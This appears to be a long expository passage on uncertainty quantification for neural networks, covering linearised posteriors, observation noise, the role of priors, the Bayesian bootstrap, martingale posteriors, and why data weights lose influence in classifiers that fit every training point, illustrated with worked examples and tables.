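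Another approach is to sample the posterior of a whole network, which takes a lot of computation. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) drew up to 10 million samples for small networks. As the networks grew, the posterior distributions of many individual weights became more like the prior. The researchers explain this with a local approximation in which, as in the linear case, the posterior variance equals the prior variance along every direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged.

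This resemblance does not show that the data had no effect on the posterior. One of their examples is a linear network with M hidden neurons. Each neuron's incoming weight is multiplied by its outgoing weight, and the network's slope is the sum of these M products. If the data determine that the slope is 1, the covariance between the two weights of each neuron is 1/M. With 100 neurons this is only 0.01, so any single pair looks almost independent, but the 100 products still add up to 1 on average. The researchers also found strong patterns of correlation between weights in larger networks trained on real measurements. Some of the remaining freedom in the weights comes from redundant neurons, as in Rügamer's study, and does not affect the predictions.

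### Varying a trained network without changing its fit

Most users already have a trained network and cannot afford millions of samples. They can replace it with a linear approximation around its trained weights θ̂:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ̂, x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂).

Here J(x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights, so J(x) takes the place of the input in the two-point example. A change in the weights leaves the approximate training outputs unchanged if its product with J(x) is zero at every training input.

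A weight change that leaves the linearised network's outputs unchanged preserves the real network's outputs only approximately. Suppose a model predicts abx and has learned a = b = 1 from a training point with input x = 1 and target 1. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount ε changes the prediction at that point to 1 − ε². The change is negligible for ε = 0.01, but for ε = 0.5 the prediction falls to 0.75. The linear approximation predicts exactly 1 in both cases. For this reason, the guarantees of the methods described here are for the linearised network.

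Joseph Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, add normal noise with standard deviation γ to the trained weights and then refit the linear approximation to the training data by gradient descent. Refitting removes the part of the noise that changes the training outputs and keeps the rest, just as gradient descent kept c in the two-point example. Repeating this with fresh noise produces an ensemble. They proved that, under squared error, its predictions follow the noiseless Gaussian process formula, with variance

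γ²[k(x, x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹k(X, x)].

The neural tangent kernel k(x, x′) is the product of J(x) and J(x′). The proof assumes that no training example's J(x) is a combination of the others.

The theory does not cover the cross-entropy loss, under which an exact minimum may not exist, but the researchers also tested the method on classifiers. For a small network trained on images of clothing, the method added 89 seconds to the 158 seconds needed to train the original network, while a deep ensemble took 1,587 seconds. They used the entropy of the averaged prediction to distinguish images of clothing from images of another kind. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the method scored 0.904, the deep ensemble 0.876 and the original network 0.840. On handwritten digits, the method scored 0.930 and the deep ensemble 0.932. These scores support using the method to detect unfamiliar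 images, but they do not isolate epistemic uncertainty, because the entropy of an averaged prediction measures total uncertainty.

In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) skip the refitting. They draw random changes to the weights and remove the part that would alter the training outputs. Doing this for the whole dataset at once would require inverting an enormous matrix, so their algorithm handles one small batch at a time and cycles through the batches until the change no longer alters the outputs on any of them. They ran it on image models with 28 million weights.

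They proved that the variance of the linearised network is zero at every training input. At a new input, the variance is positive if that input's J(x) is not a combination of the training examples' J(x). In the two-point example, (0, 0, 1) meets this condition and (0.6, 0.8, 0) does not. They cite theoretical work suggesting that large networks usually meet it. But a positive variance can be far too small, and its size again depends on a scale that the user must choose or estimate.

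### Observation noise

The calculations so far assume that the training answers are exactly right. If the answers contain independent normal noise with variance σ², we replace the matrix K in both Gaussian process formulas with K + σ²I, which adds σ² to each diagonal entry.

With σ² = 0.25 in the two-point example, the posterior of w₁ has mean 1/(1 + σ²) = 0.8 and variance σ²/(1 + σ²) = 0.2. The variance therefore rises from 0 to 0.2 at the observed input (1, 0, 0) and from 0.64 to 0.712 at (0.6, 0, 0.8), but stays at 1 at (0, 0, 1). Ten observations of (1, 0, 0) instead of one would reduce the variance at that input to about 0.02. The posterior therefore passes the earlier test for noisy answers.

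The mean prediction at (1, 0, 0) is now 0.8 although the observed answer is 1, so it no longer fits the data exactly. A model that assumes noise attributes part of each answer to it. Conversely, a network that reproduces noisy answers exactly behaves like a posterior mean under the false assumption that there is no noise. In *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) describe this as misspecification and correct it by changing the loss to

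½ Σ(f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)² + ½β‖θ − θ₀‖².

The second term penalises the squared distance between the weights θ and their starting values θ₀. They proved that a sufficiently wide network trained this way ends close to the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with noise variance β. The prior mean is the untrained network's random function, but they also showed how to replace it with any function the user chooses.

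The penalty gives the right mean but not the right variance. In the two-point example, training that starts at a ends at w₁ = (1 + βa)/(1 + β). With β = 0.25 and standard normal starts, w₁ varies too little from run to run. The missing variation comes from the noise in the answers, and adding fresh random noise with variance β to each answer before every run restores it.

| Procedure | Mean of w₁ | Variance of w₁ |
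|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, noise variance 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Random starts, no penalty | 1 | 0 |
| Random starts with penalty | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Random starts with penalty and noisy answers | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Researchers call the procedure in the last row "sample-then-optimise". *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) adapts it to linearised networks. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) explains that it is also valid when only the last layer is trained, because the network is then linear in the trained weights. When the procedure is applied to all the weights of an ordinary network, the approximation "may be very crude", according to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024). When every layer of a very wide network is trained, the spread across random starts still differs from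 the posterior variance under the neural tangent kernel.

Assumptions about noise also explain a disagreement over what counts as a good posterior. The linearised Laplace approximation, a standard Bayesian method for trained networks, allows for noise and so gives positive variance at the training inputs. In the two-point example, with a noise variance and a prior variance of 1, this variance is 0.5 at both observed inputs. Miani and colleagues call this underfitting, because sampled networks no longer reproduce the training predictions. They rightly limit the criticism to data with little noise, such as clearly labelled images. If the answers are noisy, zero variance at the training inputs is a mistake, so the user has to decide which case applies.

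### Whether the uncertainty comes from the prior or the data

A sceptic could accept these calculations and still deny that they measure a lack of data. The variance of 1 at (0, 0, 1) is the prior variance we chose, and the two observations did not change it. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) raises this concern about deep networks, where researchers usually choose normal priors on the weights for convenience, with little guarantee that these priors give meaningful uncertainty far from the training data.

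More data may not remove this uncertainty if the network also grows. When Fisher and Marzouk increased the number of examples, the input dimension and the width in proportion, the variance of the predictions under their constructed settings did not shrink. They conclude that the prior probably keeps influencing such networks' predictions even as the data grow. This conclusion is limited because the number of weights grew much faster than the number of examples, so the data constrained each larger network less than the one before. It is also limited because they used the training answers to construct the settings, whereas a true prior is fixed in advance. In their experiments with randomly drawn settings, conditioning on the data did reduce the variance.

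An unsuitable prior can also harm the predictions themselves. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that networks with carefully sampled posteriors could do worse than ordinary trained networks when the test inputs differed systematically from the training inputs. They trace this to linear dependencies among the input features, which leave some weights undetermined. For example, if one pixel is black in every training image, its weight multiplies zero throughout training, so the weight's posterior equals its prior. If the pixel is bright in a test image, each sampled network multiplies it by a different random weight. In the two-point example, the posterior predictions at (1, 0, 0.5) are 1 + 0.5t, while the most probable weight vector, (1, 2, 0), predicts 1. These disturbances average out in a linear model, but they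 may not in a network, because its later layers transform them nonlinearly. Izmailov and colleagues propose different priors to make the networks more robust.

Bayesians reply that one should judge a prior by the functions it favours. Andrew Gordon Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that a prior over weights has no meaning on its own. The network's architecture turns it into a prior over functions, and a well-chosen architecture favours useful ones. For instance, an image network can be built to respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears. A vague prior over weights can therefore imply a rather specific prior over functions. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that the usual alternative is to ignore epistemic uncertainty. In the two-point example, someone who uses only the least-norm solution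 predicts 0 at (0, 0, 1) with no uncertainty. That is a stronger claim about t than N(0, 1), and the data support it no better.

This reply is a convincing defence of using some prior, since every prediction at (0, 0, 1) needs an assumption about t. The data also matter, because the training inputs and the kernel together determine where the variance falls and by what fraction. But none of this makes a particular prior correct, and the priors that predict best may not give high uncertainty away from the data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) illustrates this conflict with observations of a repeating pattern. A prior that allows only periodic functions continues the pattern beyond the observed range with little uncertainty, which is right if the pattern does continue. A prior that allows any smooth function gives high uncertainty there, which marks the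 new inputs as unfamiliar, but it cannot predict their outputs.

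## The Bayesian bootstrap and what it assumes about future data

The posterior variance of a Gaussian process depends on a prior over functions, and the data may not reveal whether that prior has the right scale. Bootstrap methods refit a model to many altered versions of the same data and treat the variation among the fits as uncertainty. They rely on an assumption about future data instead of an explicitly chosen prior.

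### Resampling and reweighting

Bradley Efron proposed the ordinary bootstrap in 1979. It draws n times at random with replacement from a dataset of n observations, so some observations appear more than once and others drop out. It then fits the model to this resample. Repeating both steps many times gives a set of estimates, and their variation approximates how much the estimate would vary across new datasets of the same size.

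Suppose a model predicts the same constant for every observation, and the observations are 1 and 2. The constant that minimizes squared error is their mean, 1.5. The four equally likely resamples are (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), with means 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The standard deviation of these means is 0.35.

A resample amounts to giving each observation a weight, namely its count divided by n, as Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification*. In 1981 Rubin replaced these jumpy weights with continuous ones and called the result the Bayesian bootstrap. These are weights on the data points, not the adjustable weights inside a network. With zᵢ for the i-th observation and ℓ(θ, zᵢ) for its loss under the parameters θ, the algorithm is:

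1. Draw data weights v₁, …, vₙ from the Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, under which all sets of positive weights that add up to one are equally likely.
2. Find the θ that minimises the weighted loss v₁ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + vₙℓ(θ, zₙ).
3. Repeat with fresh data weights and treat the resulting values of θ as posterior samples.

A computer can produce the data weights by drawing n independent exponential random numbers and dividing each by their sum.

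For the observations 1 and 2, the data weights are 1 − U and U, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. The weighted loss for a constant m is (1 − U)(1 − m)² + U(2 − m)², which has its minimum at m = 1 + U. The standard deviation of the fitted constant is 1/√12, or about 0.29. A constant cannot fit both observations, so the data weights determine where the fit falls between them.

The two bootstraps disagree here only because the dataset is so small. For a mean, the variance under Rubin's method is n/(n + 1) times the variance under Efron's, a ratio of 2/3 for two observations and 0.99 for a hundred. The methods differ more in interpretation. Efron's bootstrap simulates collecting other datasets, whereas Rubin's keeps the observed data fixed and describes beliefs about the distribution they came from.

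*Bayesian Bootstrap Inference for the ROC Surface* (2018) derives Rubin's weights from a prior. Let ω₁, …, ωₙ be the unknown probabilities of the n observed values. Rubin's prior is proportional to 1/(ω₁ω₂⋯ωₙ). The probability of seeing each value once is proportional to ω₁ω₂⋯ωₙ, so the two products cancel, and after seeing the data, every set of probabilities that adds up to one is equally likely. The prior gives no probability to values outside the sample.

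Rubin warned that both bootstraps rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions". Aitkin (2008), in *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*, quotes two of his questions. Is it reasonable to assume that the sample already contains every possible value? Shouldn't two values that lie close together have similar probabilities?

### Uncertainty about a parameter as uncertainty about unseen data

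The commuter from the beginning is unsure of her average travel time because she has not yet taken most of her rides. If she had a record of every ride, she could calculate it. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) builds a general method on this idea. The user specifies a forecast for the next observation given those seen so far, instead of a prior on the parameters. A computer then draws an observation from the forecast, adds it to the data, updates the forecast, and continues for a very long time. Fitting the model to the whole sequence, real and simulated, gives one value of θ. Repeating the simulation gives many values, and their distribution is the martingale posterior.

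In symbols, let F∞ be the distribution of values in the completed infinite sequence. Each simulation returns

θ∞ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(θ, z) over z drawn from F∞.

The martingale posterior probability of a set A is the probability that θ∞ falls in A, given the n real observations. All the randomness in θ∞ comes from the simulated future observations.

A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 connects this procedure to ordinary Bayesian inference. Suppose the forecast is the usual Bayesian one, which averages the model's predictions over the current posterior. Doob proved that the posterior mean then converges as simulated data accumulate, and that its limit varies across simulations according to the posterior given the observed data. Simulating future data this way is therefore equivalent to sampling from that posterior. The theorem requires different parameter values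 to imply different distributions of data, since otherwise even infinite data could not determine the parameter.

We can illustrate the theorem with the observations 1 and 2, normal noise with variance 1, and a standard normal prior on the constant. The posterior mean is 1 and the posterior variance is 1/3. The forecast for the third observation y has mean 1 and variance 4/3, which combines the noise with the uncertainty about the constant. Once y arrives, the posterior mean becomes (3 + y)/4, which is still 1 on average. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale, which gives the method its name. The third observation contributes 1/12 to the variance of the eventual mean, and the fourth contributes 1/20. With all later observations included, the total is 1/3, the same as the original posterior variance. Fong and colleagues ran this kind of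 simulation with ten real observations and 1,000 simulated ones, and the result was very close to the exact posterior.

Bayesian models traditionally assume that observations are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every observation independently from it. The prior describes that random choice of distribution.

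Fong and colleagues need only a weaker condition. Given the data so far, the forecast for the hundredth future observation must be the same as the forecast for the next one. This ensures that the simulation converges and does not drift away from the original forecast. A rule that copies a random earlier observation and adds noise breaks the condition, because later draws can copy the noisy copies and add more noise. Forecasts therefore get wider the further ahead they are.

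Wu and Williamson (2024) use exchangeability in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* and describe it as a weaker requirement than the condition of Fong and colleagues. It is actually stronger, but this does not harm their construction, because every exchangeable sequence also meets that condition. Both conditions require only that successive forecasts be consistent with one another, so even a very unrealistic forecast can satisfy them.

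The Bayesian bootstrap, for example, forecasts that the next observation will repeat one of the earlier ones, each with equal probability. This works like an urn that starts with one ball for each observation. We draw a ball at random, return it with a copy, and draw again. If the observations are 1 and 2, then after two draws the urn contains one, two or three 2s among its four balls, each with probability 1/3. As the draws continue, the share of 2s approaches a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1. The mean of all the balls therefore approaches 1 + U, the same answer we got from the data weights. Efron's bootstrap starts from the same urn but never adds copies, and it calculates the estimate from the n draws alone.

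The simulation needs many draws. After only two, the mean of the urn is 1.25, 1.5 or 1.75, and its variance across runs is half the final value. Lopes and colleagues tested a version that simulates only as many observations as there are real ones. With 1,000 real observations from a skewed distribution, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean in 81% of trials, compared with 93% for the full Bayesian bootstrap.

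### Forecasts that allow new values

A Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over distributions, lets the forecast include new values. It has a base distribution H and a concentration c, which sets how many real observations H counts for. After n observations, the next one repeats an earlier one with probability n/(n + c) and is a new draw from H with probability c/(n + c).

Wu and Williamson describe how to fit a model under this forecast:

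1. Choose H, c and a large number T.
2. Draw T invented observations from H.
3. Draw n + T data weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 for each real observation and c/T for each invented one.
4. Find the θ that minimises the weighted loss over all n + T observations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each posterior sample.

The invented observations receive a share c/(n + c) of the total weight on average. Using a finite T is an approximation that improves as T grows.

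We can calculate the result exactly for the constant model. The constant's posterior mean equals the mean of the forecast for the next observation, and its posterior variance equals the variance of that forecast divided by n + c + 1. The table uses the observations 1 and 2 and a standard normal H.

| Concentration c | Chance that the next observation is new | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
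|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The uncertainty rises at first and then falls as c increases, because a large c represents confidence that H is the true distribution, not caution.

When c = 0, the invented observations receive no weight. The weights of the real observations then follow Dirichlet(1, …, 1), and the procedure is exactly the Bayesian bootstrap. Every future observation in the forecast repeats an old one. Fong and colleagues point out that if the quantity is continuous, the forecast gives probability zero to any new value that arrives.

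In regression and classification, an observation is an input together with its answer. With c = 0, the simulated future therefore contains only training inputs, each with an answer already observed for it, however long the simulation runs. A positive c can introduce unseen inputs, but this requires choosing an H that produces realistic inputs with suitable answers. For images, Wu and Williamson construct H by blending training examples.

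### Why the forecast works in classical statistics

The commuter's next ride might take 26.3 minutes, a time she has never recorded. A forecast of 26 or 27 minutes would be wrong but would hardly affect her estimate of the average. In many classical problems, the estimate depends on future data only through such averages, which a large sample gives quite accurately.

We can make this precise for a model with one parameter. Let θ̂ be the ordinary fit, and let gᵢ be the slope of observation i's loss at θ̂. A positive slope means that a smaller θ would suit that observation better, and a negative slope means that a larger one would. At the ordinary fit, the slopes add up to zero. Random data weights upset this balance, and the fit moves until the weighted slopes cancel again. If J is the average curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the slopes change with θ, the new fit is approximately

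θ̂ − (v₁g₁ + … + vₙgₙ)/J.

For large n, this has a normal distribution around θ̂ with variance close to I/(nJ²), where I is the average of the squared slopes. In the constant model with half the squared error as the loss, the slopes at 1.5 are 0.5 and −0.5, so I = 0.25 and J = 1. For two observations, the formula gives a variance of 0.125, compared with the exact value of 0.083. For fifty 1s and fifty 2s, it gives 0.00250, compared with 0.00248.

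With several parameters, I and J become matrices and the variance becomes J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, 2017) proves this for general losses, following a proof in Newton's 1991 doctoral thesis, *The weighted likelihood bootstrap and an algorithm for prepivoting*.

The formula also links the method to ordinary Bayesian inference. If the loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to an observation, and the model is correct, then I and J are equal in large samples. The variance reduces to 1/(nJ), which is also the large-sample variance of the Bayesian posterior, because the data then outweigh any reasonable prior. In 1994 Newton and Raftery used this agreement to recommend randomly weighted fits as approximate posterior samples for parametric models. Lo (1987), in *A Large Sample Study of the Bayesian Bootstrap*,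 had already given a large-sample justification of Rubin's original method. *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* (2026), which dates from 1991, shows that five approaches, including classical approximations, Efron's bootstrap and Rubin's, tend to give the same inference in large samples.

When the model's assumption about the noise is false, the Bayesian bootstrap can do better than the standard posterior. Suppose we fit the constant model to the fifty 1s and fifty 2s and wrongly assume a noise variance of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior variance of the constant is 0.01, four times the roughly 0.0025 that the spread of the data implies. The Bayesian bootstrap gives nearly the right value because it measures that spread directly. Lyddon and colleagues recommend it because it does not require the fitted model to be true.

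The same property is a weakness when the assumption about the noise is correct. In the *Discussion of the Paper by Newton and Raftery* (1994), A. P. Grieve showed that for a large family of models, the randomly weighted estimate of a mean has the same distribution whichever model one assumes, so it does not use information that the model contains. For example, suppose the noise variance is known to be 1 and both observations happen to be 1.5. The posterior variance of the mean under a flat prior is 1/2, but the Bayesian bootstrap gives a variance of zero, because any weighted average of the two observations is 1.5.

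Simulations support the crude forecast when the target is an average. Aitkin drew 1,000 samples of 40 families from a population of 648 and calculated 95% intervals for mean income. The Bayesian bootstrap's intervals contained the true mean in 92.7% of samples, compared with 93.3% for Efron's bootstrap and 94.5% for the standard interval based on a normal distribution. Aitkin also tried a prior that, more realistically, gave some probability to unobserved incomes between the smallest and the largest in the sample. The intervals became slightly longer, but their coverage fell to 92.5% because the prior spread the extra probability evenly over the range, although the incomes were skewed.

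For other targets, unseen values matter even in a small model. If the commuter wants to estimate her longest possible ride, the Bayesian bootstrap always returns the longest one she has recorded. Lopes and colleagues list the sample maximum, heavy-tailed distributions, and high-dimensional problems among the cases where the bootstrap can fail.

### Conditions that an interpolating network breaks

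The large-sample argument relies on three conditions, and an overparameterised network normally breaks all of them.

| Condition | Why the argument needs it | Network that fits every training point |
|---|---|---|
| Many data per parameter | The averages I and J must be accurate | Often has more parameters than data |
| Identifiable parameters | The formula inverts J, so the loss must curve in every direction | Can change its weights without changing the training outputs |
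| A regular optimum | The approximation needs an isolated, smooth minimum | Has a connected set of minima under squared error, and no finite minimum under cross-entropy |

In the two-point example with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the average curvature is 1/2 for each of the first two weights and zero for the third. J therefore has no inverse, and the formula gives no variance for the third weight.

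In *Weighted Bayesian bootstrap for scalable posterior distributions*, Newton, Polson and Xu (2021) extend the method to models with a penalty on the parameters and try it on neural networks. But they say their justification holds only in a "relatively narrow asymptotic sense", and that the situation is very different when the number of parameters grows with the amount of data.

Several separate minima can make the Bayesian bootstrap's probabilities wrong even without overparameterisation. Suppose a posterior has two peaks, with 80% of the probability under one of them. An optimiser that moves to the nearest peak may find each from half of its starting points, whatever the data weights are. The set of fits would then give each peak a probability of 50%. *The Bayesian Bootstrap Is Not a Free Lunch* tests whether the method can reproduce such a split, using a posterior with several peaks and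 an 80% probability that the parameter is positive.

If these conditions fail, the guarantee no longer holds, but that doesn't prove the Bayesian bootstrap's answer wrong. The bootstrap predicts that future data will repeat the observed points. This is usually harmless when a model has to compromise between data points, but Wu and Williamson argue that it becomes a serious misspecification when a network fits them all.

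## The argument that the Bayesian bootstrap fails when every point is fitted

The Bayesian bootstrap forecasts that every future observation will repeat an old one, which is false for almost any real dataset. Wu and Williamson argue that a classical model can tolerate the false forecast but an overparameterised network cannot, and they extend the criticism to deep ensembles. Their argument has five steps:

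1. The network separates the training data, and training continues until it approaches its limit.
2. Positive data weights do not change that limit, as long as they stay within fixed bounds.
3. A deep ensemble could therefore reach any solution that the Bayesian bootstrap reaches, and vice versa.
4. Real future data contain new inputs, not just repeats.
5. Forecasting only repeats does little harm when a model cannot fit every point, because different data weights then give different fits. When the model fits every point, the fits no longer differ, and the uncertainty about new inputs goes missing.

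They conclude that both methods are overconfident because they rest on a false assumption about future data. The argument is convincing for the data weights, which have very little effect in the cases it covers, but less so for deep ensembles, because their spread comes from random starting weights and not from a forecast of future data.

### Training to the limit

The proof applies to classifiers whose loss shrinks exponentially as the score of the correct label grows, as cross-entropy does. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. Gradient descent must find weights that classify every training point correctly, and any penalty on large weights must shrink towards zero. The proof also assumes that the output changes smoothly with the weights, which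 is not true of ReLU networks. Wu and Williamson acknowledge this gap and found that adding bias terms made little difference in practice.

Image classifiers often separate their training data, but standard training stops well short of the limit. Wu and Williamson tested their own replacement for deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 by training for 200 passes with a fixed penalty on large weights. This penalty stops the weights from growing forever, so the theorem does not cover those networks.

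Language models come close to the required conditions only at some stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large collection of text, often in roughly one pass. It takes a step on each passage and may never return to it, so training does not approach a limit. The model also could not fit every prediction, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents. Data weights matter here because each one scales the only step that its passage contributes. Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model to a much smaller set of examples. A large model can fit such a set exactly, but developers often stop after a few passes. The argument therefore does not apply to one-pass pretraining, though it could apply to a classifier fine-tuned to convergence.

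When labels conflict, data weights still affect the solution however long training lasts. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved this for linear classifiers in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, showing that the data weights determine the solution on any part of the data that no boundary can separate. For example, if the same input appears once as "plus" and once as "minus", its predicted probability of "plus" settles at the "plus" example's share of the two examples' combined data weight.

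### Why data weights lose their influence

Let ρ be the norm of a linear classifier's weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Let m be the score the classifier would give an example's correct label if we rescaled its weights to norm one. The actual score is then ρm, and the exponential loss on the example is exp(−ρm). The logistic loss is almost the same once the score is large. If the example has data weight v, its contribution to the total loss is

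v·exp(−ρm) = exp(−ρ(m − log v/ρ)).

The data weight v therefore has the same effect as lowering m by (log v)/ρ. For v = 10, this shift is 0.23 when ρ is 10 and 0.023 when ρ is 100. On separable data, ρ grows without limit during training, so the shift shrinks to zero for any fixed positive v. Every set of such weights then leads to the same largest-margin direction.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler explanation for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. The largest-margin boundary depends on where the examples are, not on how many copies of each there are, so the weight doesn't move it.

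A data weight of zero would remove its example and could move the boundary. The Bayesian bootstrap never gives a weight of exactly zero, but some weights can be very close to it. With 60,000 training images, the smallest weight is typically about 1/60,000 of the average, and the largest is about 12 times the average. Wu and Williamson therefore prove their result for a "stabilised" version, which adds a small constant to every weight.

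Xu and colleagues proved that linear classifiers converge to the largest-margin direction whatever the data weights, provided those weights lie between 1/M and M for some fixed M. For networks, they proved only that as the penalty on large network weights shrinks to zero, the best solution's margin, measured after rescaling its network weights to norm one, approaches the largest possible value. Two networks can both have this margin and still predict differently at unseen inputs, and gradient descent may not find the best solution.

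Convergence is also very slow. In the two-point example, suppose (1, 0, 0) has the label "plus" and (0, 1, 0) has the label "minus", with data weights v₁ and v₂ that add up to one. If training starts from zero and uses the exponential loss with very small steps, the classifier's weights after training time t are

(log(1 + v₁t), −log(1 + v₂t), 0),

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With equal data weights, the boundary runs exactly between the two inputs, and the unseen input (0.8, 1, 0) falls on the "minus" side. The table compares this with data weights of 0.9 and 0.1, using the logistic function to turn scores into probabilities.

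| Training time t | "Plus" at (0.8, 1, 0), equal data weights | "Plus" at (0.8, 1, 0), data weights 0.9 and 0.1 | "Plus" at (1, 1, 0), data weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

The two classifiers disagree about the label of (0.8, 1, 0) until t reaches about 66,000. Their probabilities are still far apart when t is a million.

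At (1, 1, 0), the data weights affect the prediction however long training continues. This input lies exactly on the largest-margin boundary, and its score approaches log(v₁/v₂), so the probability of "plus" approaches v₁. In the Bayesian bootstrap, v₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the predictions at this input stay spread over that whole range. The members of a deep ensemble have equal data weights, so their predictions all approach 0.5. In the limit, the two methods give the same boundary direction but not the same probability at every input. This difference matters little in practice because it persists only in a strip around the boundary that narrows as training continues.

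Wu and Williamson found a similar pattern when they trained small networks on five clusters of points in a plane. Under the Bayesian bootstrap, uncertainty was low almost everywhere except near the boundaries between classes. But they computed uncertainty from the averaged prediction, so their measure captured total uncertainty.

Xu and colleagues point out that early stopping and strong penalties on large network weights both keep ρ finite, so the data weights continue to matter. They add that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, does not keep ρ finite, because the network weights can still grow.

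The choice of loss matters too. Wang and colleagues studied losses that shrink like 1/sᵅ as the score s grows, where α is a positive constant, which is much slower than exponential decay. They proved that with these losses, linear classifiers converge to a direction that does depend on the data weights. With α = 1 and data weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first weight in the two-point example becomes 9^(1/3), or about 2.1, times as large as the second, ignoring signs. The input (0.8, 1, 0) then stays on the "plus" side forever. In experiments with networks, combining data weights with such a loss improved test accuracy by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy when the test data had a different mix of groups or classes from the training data.

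In classification, then, the exponential loss, and not the exact fit alone, cancels the data weights. But a different loss would not give the Bayesian bootstrap the missing uncertainty at (0, 0, 1), because both training inputs have a zero in the third place, which keeps the classifier's third weight at its starting value under any loss.

With squared error, an exact fit has zero loss on every example, so it minimises the weighted loss for any positive data weights. In a linear model, gradient descent from a given starting point reaches the same exact fit whatever the data weights. In a nonlinear network, the data weights can change the path training takes, and therefore which exact fit it reaches.

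### Possible solutions and likely ones

The equivalence theorem concerns which solutions each method can reach, but the spread of a method's predictions depends on how often it reaches each one. Suppose two methods can reach the same two exact fits, which predict 0 and 1 at some new input. If one method finds each fit half the time, its predictions there have a variance of 0.25, while if the other finds one of the fits only once in a hundred runs, its variance is about 0.01. Wu and Williamson say in their appendix that the theorem does not cover these probabilities, and that data weights may influence early training and so change which solution a network reaches.

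Another difficulty is where the randomness comes from. In a martingale posterior, it is all supposed to come from simulated future data. But if those data only repeat the training points and the network fits them all, many exact fits minimise the loss equally well, and the random starting weights determine which one training reaches. Wu and Williamson gave the networks different starting weights under both methods, so they compared a deep ensemble with a deep ensemble that also had data weights. Similar results from the two methods suggest that the data weights add little, but not that data weights alone would reproduce the ensemble's spread.

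This weakens the criticism of deep ensembles, because one can interpret an ensemble without any forecast of repeats. In the regression version of the two-point example, an ensemble with starting weights drawn from N(0, 1) gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior with that prior, even though one can also interpret it as a Bayesian bootstrap with a false forecast. The argument does refute the claim that an ensemble's spread is justified because it approximates the Bayesian bootstrap, but it does not show that the spread is too small. That depends on whether the starting weights amount to a suitable prior.

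### Repeats and new inputs in the two-point example

In the regression version, the answers are 1 at (1, 0, 0) and 2 at (0, 1, 0). The Bayesian bootstrap minimises v₁(w₁ − 1)² + v₂(w₂ − 2)², where v₁ and v₂ are the data weights. Training from w = 0 ends at w = (1, 2, 0) whenever both data weights are positive, so the predictions have zero spread at every input.

Under the ordinary bootstrap, half the resamples contain both observations and again give (1, 2, 0). A quarter contain only the first, which gives (1, 0, 0), and a quarter contain only the second, which gives (0, 2, 0). The fitted w₁ is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 3/16. The fitted w₂ is 2 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 3/4. The third weight is zero in every fit.

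The table also shows what happens if each starting weight comes independently from N(0, 1).

| Method | Variance at (1, 0, 0), observed | Variance at (0, 1, 0), observed | Variance at (0, 0, 1), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian bootstrap, zero start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary bootstrap, zero start | 3/16 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Deep ensemble, random starts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bayesian bootstrap, random starts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
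| Ordinary bootstrap, random starts | 7/16 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact posterior, N(0, 1) prior and no noise | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the answers are free of noise and training starts from zero weights, the ordinary bootstrap puts all its uncertainty in the wrong places. Its predictions vary at the two inputs whose answers we know but not at (0, 0, 1), where the data provide no information. With random starting weights, the Bayesian bootstrap matches the deep ensemble exactly, but only because both get their variance at (0, 0, 1) from those weights.

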